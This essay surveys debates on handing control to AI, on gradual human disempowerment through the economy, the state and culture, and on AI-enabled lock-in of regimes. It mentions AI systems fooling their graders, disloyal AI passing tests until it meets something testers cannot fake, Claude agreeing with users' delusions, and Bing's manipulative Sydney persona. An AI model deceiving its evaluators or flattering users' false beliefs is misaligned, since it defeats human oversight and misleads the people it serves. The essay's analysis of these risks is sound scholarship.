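Other sceptics doubt that superintelligence is coming at all. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, says there is no risk of it and that the danger is the "technofascists" who control the software. If she is right, AI takeover is much less likely, but rule by a small group is not.

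### Giving up control on purpose

In autumn 2026, people in the AI industry began to argue publicly about whether humanity should voluntarily hand control to AI. Parekh (2026) defines "handoverism" as the idea that humanity will, or should, let AI control its future, "gently, and by choice". The term covers both a prediction and a recommendation, so it can apply to someone who expects a handover but dislikes the idea.

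Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes such a person, an employee of a large AI company. He told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. He still thought it much better than everyone dying, which he feared most.

The writer Scott Alexander goes further. He describes several forms a handover could take, and according to Teslo he seems to favour the one he calls "God". If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's than keep giving it orders. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was so benevolent. This would be especially hard with systems that have learned to fool their graders, since they might pass the tests without being aligned.

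It isn't clear how many people agree with him. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, and says the general public strongly opposes it. Teslo's figure is weak evidence because it is an impression, and she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she wrote the essay.

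Axios reported, citing sources, that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in full, Dario Amodei denied believing this. He wrote that people should never give up self-determination for the sake of efficiency, and that the case against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI. He is happy for AI to do particular tasks, such as driving cars or designing cancer drugs, but he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

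Williams does not believe the denial. He thinks it is reasonable to read Amodei's essays as supporting handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) mentions a 2023 Anthropic slide that describes a "utopia ruled by God in a box". Mowshowitz knows of the slide but doubts that the company fully approved it, and he finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He also thinks the criticism in Axios largely came from OpenAI, a competitor. The public evidence that some people at Anthropic have entertained handover is stronger than the evidence that Amodei supports it.

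Many other prominent people in the field reject handover. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay" with it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, disowned what Dean Ball calls the "silent consensus" in its favour. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using aligned AI to monitor other AI and keep ahead of any misaligned systems. He admits this will fail on the current path.

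Rejecting a handover, as they do, does not prevent one. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang did not say that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Mowshowitz has found no workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI, and concludes that the only real alternative to a handover is not to build it. Barak has at least attempted such a plan, but Mowshowitz thinks it would need a limit on the speed of progress that nobody knows how to set.

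Defenders of handover can say that giving up power by choice is different from losing it. A comment in *rohinmshah's shortform*, an online discussion thread, compares humanity to the founders of a nonprofit. The founders hope to hand over control one day and retire, while the organisation continues their work better than they could and looks after them. They would see it as a failure if the new staff threw them out. On this view, whether the outcome is good depends mostly on whether humans consent to it.

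Consent matters to whether the founders have been wronged, but they have no more control over the nonprofit than if the staff had thrown them out. They can still start another one, or go to court if the staff steal their pensions, whereas humanity would have no other civilization to start and no court above the AI. Voluntarily handing control to AI is closer to signing a contract to sell oneself into slavery. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that such a contract should be void, because it uses a person's freedom to give up that freedom.

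A handover of control to AI would only be delegation if people could cancel it, as in the society that follows AI advice but could stop. If they could not cancel it, they would be permanently disempowered, even if every adult had voted for it and they lived well afterwards.

Not everyone could consent, either, because children born after the vote would live under an arrangement they had never chosen and could not change. If the public is as hostile to the idea as Williams says, an early handover would probably happen without a vote, with the staff of one or two companies deciding for everyone else. By Amodei's own statement, that would be a company usurping power, even if the company then gave the power to an AI.

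## The argument that humans could lose influence gradually

People could also lose control to AI without an attack and without any decision to hand it over. Companies, officials and private citizens might each replace people with AI because it was cheaper or better, until people had little influence left over how society ran. The best-known case for this gradual disempowerment comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their account no AI system has to rebel, and each one could do exactly what its owner asks. They make six claims:

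1. Large systems such as the economy and the state shape everyone's future. They mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People influence these systems explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
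4. The systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so one that stops serving people can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

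Kulveit and colleagues call an economy or a state "aligned" if it at least roughly gives people what they want. They don't claim that today's institutions are just. States have seized property and organised genocides, but those states still needed people, and they eventually collapsed if they could not meet their people's basic needs.

### Explicit and implicit influence

Someone in a rich country who wants a coffee can nearly always buy one. Farmers grow the beans, sailors ship them and a barista makes the drink, mostly to earn a living. The customer has some explicit influence over this trade, since she can boycott a chain that treats its workers badly. Her implicit influence is greater. Even if nobody involved cares about her, the café needs her money, which she has because some other business needs her work.

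In the United States, people do most of the buying and are paid for much of the producing. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year), and about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labour. Labour's share has hardly changed for over a century.

Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. For the same reason, their argument is hard to test.

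### The economy

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. AI might learn that other work too. A company can copy an AI system in minutes, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also have to pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for their staff, and few such obligations apply to AI. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would give employers even more reason to use AI.

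Competition would make it hard for any one company to avoid handing decisions to AI. Suppose the manager of a shipping firm takes a day to check every route that her AI system proposes, while a rival lets its system choose routes in a second. She will lose her customers unless she stops checking, even if she is right that people should oversee such decisions.

Wages might not give much warning of lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simple model in which wages rise during the first years of automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. Workers in such an economy would be earning more than ever shortly before they lost their leverage.

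After that, people might live comfortably on investments or state payments while a growing share of the economy served AI systems, for instance by building computing centres for purposes no person understood. This would be relative disempowerment. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. People might then be unable to afford food, even if entertainment was almost free.

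### Could people live on capital instead of wages?

Losing their jobs need not make people poor or powerless if they own shares, because they would earn money from the machines that replaced them. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) works out who would receive this income. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless heavy taxes or disasters such as wars interrupt the process.

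Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital used to need workers. A worker with two hammers gains little from a third, so when the rich bought more hammers, each hammer earned less, and workers earned more because they were scarcer relative to hammers. If robots could use the hammers, this would no longer happen, and the share of income going to owners would rise towards 100 percent. But if some important jobs still needed people, labour might become so scarce that its share of income rose. The economic part of the argument for gradual disempowerment therefore depends on AI replacing nearly all human work, and even very productive AI would not be enough if a few bottlenecks still required people.

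Under full automation, capital would protect only the people who owned it. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022, 42 percent held no shares. Poorer Americans who do own something often own a house, which is not useful for automated production.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. The highest recorded figure for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation the coefficient might settle at around 0.95, even if everybody saved equally and invested equally well. But the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns. If one family's capital grew by 8 percent a year and another's by 5 percent, the ratio between their fortunes would double about every 25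 years.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global tax on capital, with much higher rates for the rich, would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) objects that the debate conflates separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax.

If Trammell and Patel are right, humanity as a whole stays in charge because some humans own everything. That would avoid gradual disempowerment, but it would come close to rule by a small group.

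Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, doubts that even the rich would stay in charge. He points out that Trammell and Patel assume, mostly without saying so, that humans remain the main owners of capital, that they can still invest sensibly when AI far outthinks them, and that governments respect property rights forever. If the law let AI systems own property, they would be the best investors and end up with nearly everything. For example, if they began with 1 percent of all capital and increased it by 20 percent a year while people increased theirs by 10 percent, they would own more than half after about 53 years. These rates are invented, but a much smaller difference in returns would lead to the same result, only later.

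A law against AI ownership would formally prevent this. Mowshowitz thinks such a law would make it very hard for AI systems to do business. It would also leave human owners approving decisions they could not understand, as a formality, much as the British monarch approves laws. Owners have lost power before, in less extreme circumstances. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs.

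Owning capital protects people as long as a government enforces their property rights, so it matters whether governments would still have a reason to protect people they did not need.

### The state and the intelligence curse

A ruler with enough obedient machines could ignore soldiers and officials who refused to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues add that he might not need taxpayers either. Modern states get much of their money by taxing people's work, which gives them a reason to build schools and keep their citizens healthy. South Korea and Taiwan invested heavily in education while they were autocracies, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn both into democracies about two generations later. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have less reason to invest in their citizens.

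Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) argues that governments and companies look after people because people make them money and because people can threaten their power. AI that replaces labour would remove the first reason. For example, parents might still want human teachers for their children, but educating those children would no longer bring the state any revenue.

The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A state that lives on income from such resources is called a rentier state. Its rulers can sell oil without asking their people for much, so they may give little in return.

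Researchers disagree about whether oil makes rulers neglect their people. Some expect rulers to buy political peace with generous public services. Others expect a small elite to keep the money, because its income does not depend on anybody else's prosperity. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, give an example of each. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

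Eibl and Hertog think that rulers care most about staying in power, and that they spend on the public according to the threats they see. This fits Oman, where Sultan Qaboos came to power in 1970 during a rebellion. If they are right, AI is more worrying, because a government whose machines could put down any rebellion would lose that reason to spend on the public. Even in Oman, where people got hospitals and became much better off, they gained little influence and had no way to remove the sultan. This is roughly what relative disempowerment would look like in one country.

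Norway is the most hopeful case, a generous democracy that gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil. It was a democracy long before it found oil, so good institutions can apparently survive a new source of income. But most of Norway's revenue comes from elsewhere, and its oil industry needs Norwegian workers. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because AI could replace the workers, soldiers and officials that an oil state still needs. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives sensible rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy.

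Oil states are good evidence that a government can neglect people whose taxes it does not need, but much weaker evidence that it will, especially if those people can already vote it out.

### Could voters act in time?

Voters in democracies still have leverage, and they could use it to protect themselves before AI removes it. They could tax AI companies, give every citizen shares in them, or require human judges and officers. Kulveit and colleagues recommend several measures of this kind, including human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own. But they expect such measures mainly to delay the loss of influence. Each measure means giving up some of the benefits of AI, and the greater the loss, the harder companies will try to get around it. A country that restricted AI on its own might also fall behind others.

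Voters would also have to act after the danger was clear enough for candidates campaigning on it to win, but before voters had lost their leverage. If wages rose until shortly before they collapsed, as in the simple model, few people would want to slow automation while there was still time.

But automation will probably be more uneven than in that model, which would help voters. If AI took most office jobs ten years before it could do plumbing or nursing, millions of former office workers would be angry while they still had full voting rights. The government would still need the plumbers and nurses, who could see that AI might replace them too. Laws passed in that decade could outlast the conditions that produced them, as democracy in Norway outlasted the country's dependence on fishing and shipping.

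The objection is therefore fairly strong for established democracies if automation takes decades, but weak if it takes a few years. It hardly applies to countries without free and fair elections.

### Culture

Voters' demands depend on their beliefs and values. Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly for beliefs, practices, values, art and media, and they compare its development to evolution. A good recipe spreads because the people who use it eat well. A harmful idea can spread too, but there has been a limit to how harmful it can be, because a sect that tells its members to starve themselves soon has no one left to recruit others.

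AI could weaken this limit, because it can produce ideas, pass them on and select which ones people see. Kulveit and colleagues describe a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies would then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The character did little damage, but it spread partly because language models could easily reproduce it.

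Culture is also the clearest example of incentives that already harm people. Social media companies use software that learns what keeps users watching, whether or not it is good for them. More capable AI could find people's weaknesses faster than societies learn to resist, and it could offer patient companions that are always available. Experiments on persuasion partly support this worry, although most of the effect of a single conversation wore off within months.

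In the milder outcome, human culture might flourish but not matter much. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, some of whom now produce more elaborate traditional art than ever but remain marginal within modern states. In the worse outcome, AI systems would mostly make culture for one another that people couldn't understand.

This is the most speculative part of the argument. An ideology that no human holds could harm people only if AI systems acted on it and people had already given those systems power in the economy or the state.

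### What people already let AI decide for them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that AI is already weakening people's judgement in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had a small Claude model filter out irrelevant conversations and a larger one rate the rest from "none" to "severe". The ratings covered whether a conversation could give the user false beliefs, whether the user left moral judgements to the AI, and whether the user let it make personal decisions or write personal messages.

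In some severe cases, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them. In others, users asked dozens of times what to write to a partner and appeared to send the answers word for word.

| What the ratings measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe risk from leaving moral judgements to AI | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
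| Severe risk from leaving personal actions to AI | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had really adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had really acted against their own values | 0.018% |

Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. Actual harm is probably more common than the conversations show, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot.

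Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe risks rose over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. They could not establish why it rose. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

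Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs up more often than average. This matters because AI companies use people's preferences to train their models. But when Sharma and colleagues tested a model of human preferences of the kind used in training, it did not strongly encourage or discourage risky answers.

The study covers only one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot follow anyone over time. The AI's ratings were nearly always within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale that leaves room for error. Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so it isn't an independent check on that paper.

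Sharma and colleagues' study also provides little evidence about whole societies. They say that society could lose influence with or without much individual disempowerment. For example, an accountant who has never used a chatbot can lose his job to one, and with it the leverage the job gave him. Relying on AI in private life also needn't remove a person's influence on society, since someone who lets Claude write her love letters can still vote, strike and earn a salary.

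The connection would be closer if people relied on AI to influence institutions. In one hypothetical example, a woman who wants to save a forest asks an AI to write her comment on a planned development, and the comment misstates her view. If this happened to thousands of people, officials would have a worse idea of what the public wanted. The study did not measure how often this happens, but it shows that a small share of users defer to AI a great deal and often like doing so.

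### How each system weakens the others

If the economy stopped serving people, the state might correct it, and if the state failed to act, public opinion might put pressure on the government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence these systems have on one another can also do damage. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both the law and popular attitudes to smoking. AI companies could do the same to protect automation, and then use the extra profit to lobby harder.

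Fixing the problem in one part of society can create it in another. If a parliament taxed AI companies to pay every citizen an income, citizens who used to fund the state would come to depend on it. A later government could threaten to cut the payments, and citizens would have no taxes to withhold in response. If a state protected people from manipulative AI by controlling what they could read, it would gain a powerful way to manipulate them itself. Giving voters more direct control over the state would reduce that danger, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to AI's influence if AI had already changed what voters believed.

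These examples show that no single remedy is enough, but they leave open whether a combination would be. A country could pay its citizens partly in shares that the government does not control and let independent courts regulate manipulative AI. It would then rely less on either measure alone, although both would still depend on someone enforcing the law.

### Would AI advisers warn people?

People might agree to stop this if they could see it happening, and AI could help them see it. An AI adviser that understood the economy better than any economist could tell citizens that their influence was shrinking and help millions of them organise. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a version of this idea, in which AI "delegates" would represent people's interests faithfully and keep pace with other AI systems.

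According to this argument, aligning each AI system with its user is not enough to keep humans from losing influence. Suppose the heads of ten shipping firms each ask an honest AI adviser whether to automate their staff's jobs. Each hears that automation will weaken people's position in society, but that a firm that refuses to automate will go bankrupt. All ten replace their staff, though each would have preferred that nobody did.

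The ten firms need a binding agreement, and AI might be very useful for that. It could find terms that all ten would accept and check whether anyone was cheating. But companies that profited from automation would have AI advisers too, probably with more computing power, and could use them to find loopholes. People would also have to choose advisers that told them unwelcome things, and the thumbs-up ratings in the Claude study suggest that many would prefer more agreeable ones.

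Good advisers would probably make people more likely to notice that they were losing influence, and would make agreements easier to reach. Advisers would help most where a government was willing to enforce those agreements.

### Conflict and resistance

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would act without waiting for advice. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he objected that scenarios in which humans gradually lose influence include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out feedback that slows the process down, such as strikes, riots and new political parties. In his view, these scenarios assume that society would only watch as technology advances.

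He gives examples of people who did resist. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, campaigners have gone on hunger strike against advanced AI, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly to limit its use. He expects resistance to grow, because many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who know how to organise. He also cites psychological research suggesting that people who feel they are losing a freedom often fight to get it back.

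Jedlička calls one possible result a "social singularity". In this scenario, the expectation of very advanced AI causes an upheaval large enough to change how AI develops, perhaps before anyone has built the AI that people feared.

The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but only briefly. They argue that those who resist the pressure to automate will lose out to those who do not, and that AI could help security forces stop protests before the protests have any effect. They hardly discuss the unrest that would come before security forces could use AI in this way.

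History supports Jedlička less than his list suggests. The Luddites lost, and the screenwriters won rules on AI in their contract because studios could not make television without them. This is the kind of implicit influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove. Resistance is therefore much more likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still need the people who resist.

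Jedlička does not claim that a revolt must succeed. He says that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently. He also accepts that humans might lose influence gradually for a long time before a sudden revolution interrupted the process.

His point about differences between countries may matter more for a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent disempowerment, but the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Communist Party keeps tight control over AI in China. Humanity would lose control only if every major region did. If three regions each had an independent 50% chance of losing control, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three did. But the chances are not independent, because a region that held back would face economic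 and military pressure from the others. The stronger that pressure is, the closer the risk of all three losing control comes to the risk for a single region.

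## What would make either outcome permanent

People who lost control, whether to AI systems or to a small group, might get it back. Some researchers think AI could prevent that for millions of years. No past regime has lasted nearly that long, so their argument depends on what AI might change.

### Lock-in, persistence and path dependence

A state of affairs is locked in if it is very unlikely ever to end. Having lasted a long time does not prove that it is locked in. China had emperors for more than 2,100 years, but a revolution that began in 1911 ended the monarchy in about four months.

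Path dependence is weaker than lock-in, because it only means that an outcome depends on how earlier events happened to go. Swedes used to drive on the left out of custom, but in 1967 their government moved all traffic to the right in a single day.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in as a large drop in the number of likely long-run outcomes for something whose future had been notably uncertain. The philosopher William MacAskill prefers this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) to the one in Ord's *The Precipice*, which describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilization's future are almost impossible to change. Ord's definition would leave out a world dictator who could change his laws whenever he liked but never would, and MacAskill regards such cases as central.

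Suppose well-informed observers in 2050 think there is a 50% chance that the far future will be democratic, and by 2060 they think the chance is 1%. The end of democracy became locked in during that decade, even if dictators keep overthrowing one another. No sharp line separates lock-in from strong path dependence. In an interview quoted in *What is lock-in?*, Finnveden said more simply that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time.

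Lock-in can be good, for example if it protects basic human rights. But MacAskill argued in a February 2026 interview with Wiblin that locking in today's best guesses could also lock in mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

### A single power at the top

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and controls major matters such as taxation and the division of territory.

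A singleton need not be a tyranny. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine that hardly anyone notices because it only enforces a few background rules. A moral code could also be a singleton, if its followers favoured one another so that everyone eventually had a reason to join. In a world republic, voters might be able to change every law except the one guaranteeing elections.

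A singleton could end arms races, which independent countries find hard to do. But a bad one would be hard to remove because there would be no freer or stronger countries outside it, as Caplan also argued about world government. Bostrom adds that its people could not emigrate, and that good enough surveillance and mind control might make it permanently stable.

He thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, because people have organised themselves in ever larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) reviews theories of international relations that support the same conclusion. One theorist, Alexander Wendt, guesses that a world state will form within about 200 years, because states and people want a right to recognition that only a world state could enforce.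 But a trend that has taken thousands of years is little help in predicting whether a singleton will form by 2100.

### The argument that AI could hold a society in place

The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* has four premises:

1. AI can store goals in great detail and apply them to new situations.
2. Computers can copy those goals without error for as long as necessary.
3. AI systems can carry out the goals loyally, without ageing or needing successors.
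4. An institution that runs on such systems can protect itself against disasters and rivals.

If all four are true, an institution that already dominated the world could keep pursuing its goals for at least millions of years. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it. They assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, but not superintelligence. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a regime could last that long by forbidding all change. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if no alien civilization disturbed it.

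### Old goals in a new world

Writing preserves goals badly because nobody can ask, for example, the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never imagined. A stored AI system that had spent years learning its founders' views could answer such questions. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US constitution.

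But even a perfect record of someone's values may not settle a new case. Suppose a ruler orders his AI to keep his family in power forever. A century later, one of his descendants uploads her mind to a computer and makes a million copies. The ruler never considered whether such copies would count as family, so his stored opinions may not provide a clear answer.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many fresh copies of the original AI, telling each about the situation in a different order, and letting them compare conclusions. If they still disagree, the institution can choose something safe. It can also avoid hard cases by banning new technology, and keep even incoherent values by preventing progress in philosophy. This seems workable for an institution without rivals, but one with rivals would face Caplan's totalitarian dilemma.

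Copying the goals is much easier. If each stored copy of a digit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and a computer goes by the majority of three copies, the error rate falls to about 0.03 percent. With five copies it is about 0.001 percent. This assumes that the errors are independent. A fire could destroy all the copies if they were in one building, but an institution could spread them across the world.

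The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias) that software is already immortal in this sense and yet "consistently rots". But software usually rots because the computers around it change, and rarely because of copying errors. A program from 1995 may be useless today even if it was copied perfectly. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest against a regime that keeps its goals fixed while everything else develops.

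### Overseers that drift

A government of AI systems would avoid the problem of succession, which did much to end totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who trains an AI to imitate him closely, then fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Rulers might also be able to choose the preferences of the next generation. People would then support the regime sincerely, and it would not need to watch them.

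Death may limit dictators' rule less than this suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. But that average may be too low for totalitarian rulers, since Stalin and Mao both held power until they died.

Living forever doesn't keep anyone's values fixed. Hanson points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change a great deal, as do people's within a lifetime. An AI system that governs has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns might change its goals. People's values are a tangle of habits and intuitions, and nobody knows whether advanced AI will keep its goals any more separate from the rest of its thinking.

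*AGI and Lock-in* describes several ways a dominant institution could guard against drift in its AI systems. It could often reset them to a state it had thoroughly tested, and have them supervised by other AI systems that had learned less and so had less chance to drift. It could also test how the systems behaved in simulated emergencies, or read their internal computations directly. Aligning AI for this purpose would be easier than in a race, because the institution could use slow, expensive methods and ban any AI it did not trust.

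Tests cannot cover everything, because a disloyal system might behave well until it saw something its testers could not fake, such as the solution to an unsolved mathematical problem. Supervisors might also share the flaws of the systems they supervise, particularly if all are copies of one model. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents at one company went wrong together. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift, and are less sure of this premise than of the others.

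### Disasters, rivals and unforeseen failures

Natural disasters are probably the smallest threat. Ord estimated the existential risk from them at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that were the only danger, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years, and an AI-run institution could do better. Asteroids and large volcanic eruptions endanger people mainly because dust blocks the sun and crops fail, but computers could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

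Protection against rebels would require surveillance. In an extreme case, the institution could assign one human-level AI system to watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting roughly enough computing power for one such system cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. After a 300-fold fall, watching everyone would cost about $2.3 trillion a year, close to the $2.4 trillion that Jebari and Adler give for the world's military spending in 2023. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

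All of this assumes that the institution already dominates the world. Hanson can easily imagine many immortal powers that continue to compete, and he doubts that any of them would pull far enough ahead to rule the rest. Karnofsky thinks lock-in is a real possibility, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he agrees that competition is the hardest obstacle to remove. Technology could eliminate ageing, generational turnover, disorder and natural shocks, but one government could still attack another.

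Karnofsky gives three ways military competition might end. Whoever first automated research could gain several centuries' worth of progress in a few months. The great powers might divide up territory, including space, and agree never to attack. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody attacked. MacAskill adds that countries could jointly build AI systems to enforce a treaty, if each could verify what the others' systems were built to do. Several dictatorships could then become permanent without a single power ruling the world.

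Such arrangements might still fail for reasons nobody had foreseen. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A world government that ran on copies of a single AI system would have the same weakness on a much larger scale, and nobody outside it could help with the repairs. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty here, because a hack could do worldwide damage in a centralized world but not in a more divided one.

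### Why disempowerment could last without stable rulers

Drift in AI systems' goals and conflict between rivals are much better reasons to doubt that a dictatorship would be permanent than to doubt that human disempowerment would be. A dictator's plan fails if his AI systems' goals slowly change or if a rival conquers those systems. Human disempowerment ends only if some later ruler gives people their influence back or people become able to take it, and AI systems could fight wars and replace their governments many times without either happening.

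Karnofsky describes a future in which competition never ends but has a fairly predictable result. The digital beings that work hardest and fight hardest for resources fill most of the galaxy, and they may do little else. No ruler is secure in that world, but humans have no obvious way to influence it.

Conflict among AI systems might give people a chance to regain power, as the Second World War gave many European colonies a chance to win independence. But AI factions would have less reason than the empires did to bargain with people, because they would not need human soldiers or workers.

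### How low the hazard rate would have to be

A regime's hazard rate is the chance that it ends within the next year, given that it has survived so far. If the rate is a constant *h*, the chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*, because the regime must survive each year in turn. At 2 percent a year, a regime has a 98 percent chance of surviving one year, about a 96 percent chance of surviving two, and about a 22 percent chance of surviving the 74 years from 2026 to 2100.

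Some historical data fit a constant rate. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found that Chinese emperors' reigns ended at the same rate for over two millennia, however long the emperor had already ruled. Half of the reigns ended within 10 years. Arbesman (2011) found that a constant rate also fitted the lifespans of 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, which averaged about 220 years.

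| Hazard rate per year | Even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting 74 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% (Chinese emperors' reigns) | 10 years | 0.6% | Practically none |
| 2% | 34 years | 22% | About 1 in 600 million |
| 0.45% (ancient empires) | About 150 years | 71% | 1% |
| 0.07% | About 1,000 years | 95% | 50% |
| 0.00007% | About 1 million years | Over 99.99% | 99.9% |

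A regime would need a hazard rate about one-sixth that of the ancient empires to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the rate would have to be another 1,000 times lower. The regime would have to eliminate nearly every way in which governments have fallen, which somewhat better policing would not do. The argument about AI is that it might make this possible.

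The rates also depend on what counts as the same regime. The office of emperor lasted over two thousand years, although an emperor typically reigned for a decade. MacAskill cares more about whether values persist than whether a particular government does, and values might survive many changes of ruler.

### Why a constant rate may be wrong

States may become more fragile with age. *Resilience* describes a study with a larger dataset than Arbesman's, which found that a state's risk of ending rose for its first two centuries and then stayed high. If AI-run regimes aged the same way, the table would overstate how long they would last.

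The rate could also drop. MacAskill describes a world government that can secure its power for only 10 years, but uses those years to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government had a 90 percent chance of surviving each stage, it would have about a 48 percent chance of surviving seven stages, or 1,270 years. It would still fall eventually, because the risk would stay at 10 percent at every stage. If the risk instead halved each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent and so on, the government would have about an 81 percent chance of never falling.

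This matters for a forecast because the early stages could begin before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill expects rulers to want each extension, since power is useful for almost any goal and a ruler who might live forever has more to gain from keeping it. Societies that avoid lock-in at first could still enter it later. If the chance were 0.1 percent a year, the total risk would be 7 percent over 74 years and 63 percent over 1,000.

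William MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably but always settles. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he also compared society to molten glass that may soon set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it contentious to claim that history is malleable early on and rigid later. Change has been constant so far, and the argument that it will stop relies on technologies that do not exist yet.

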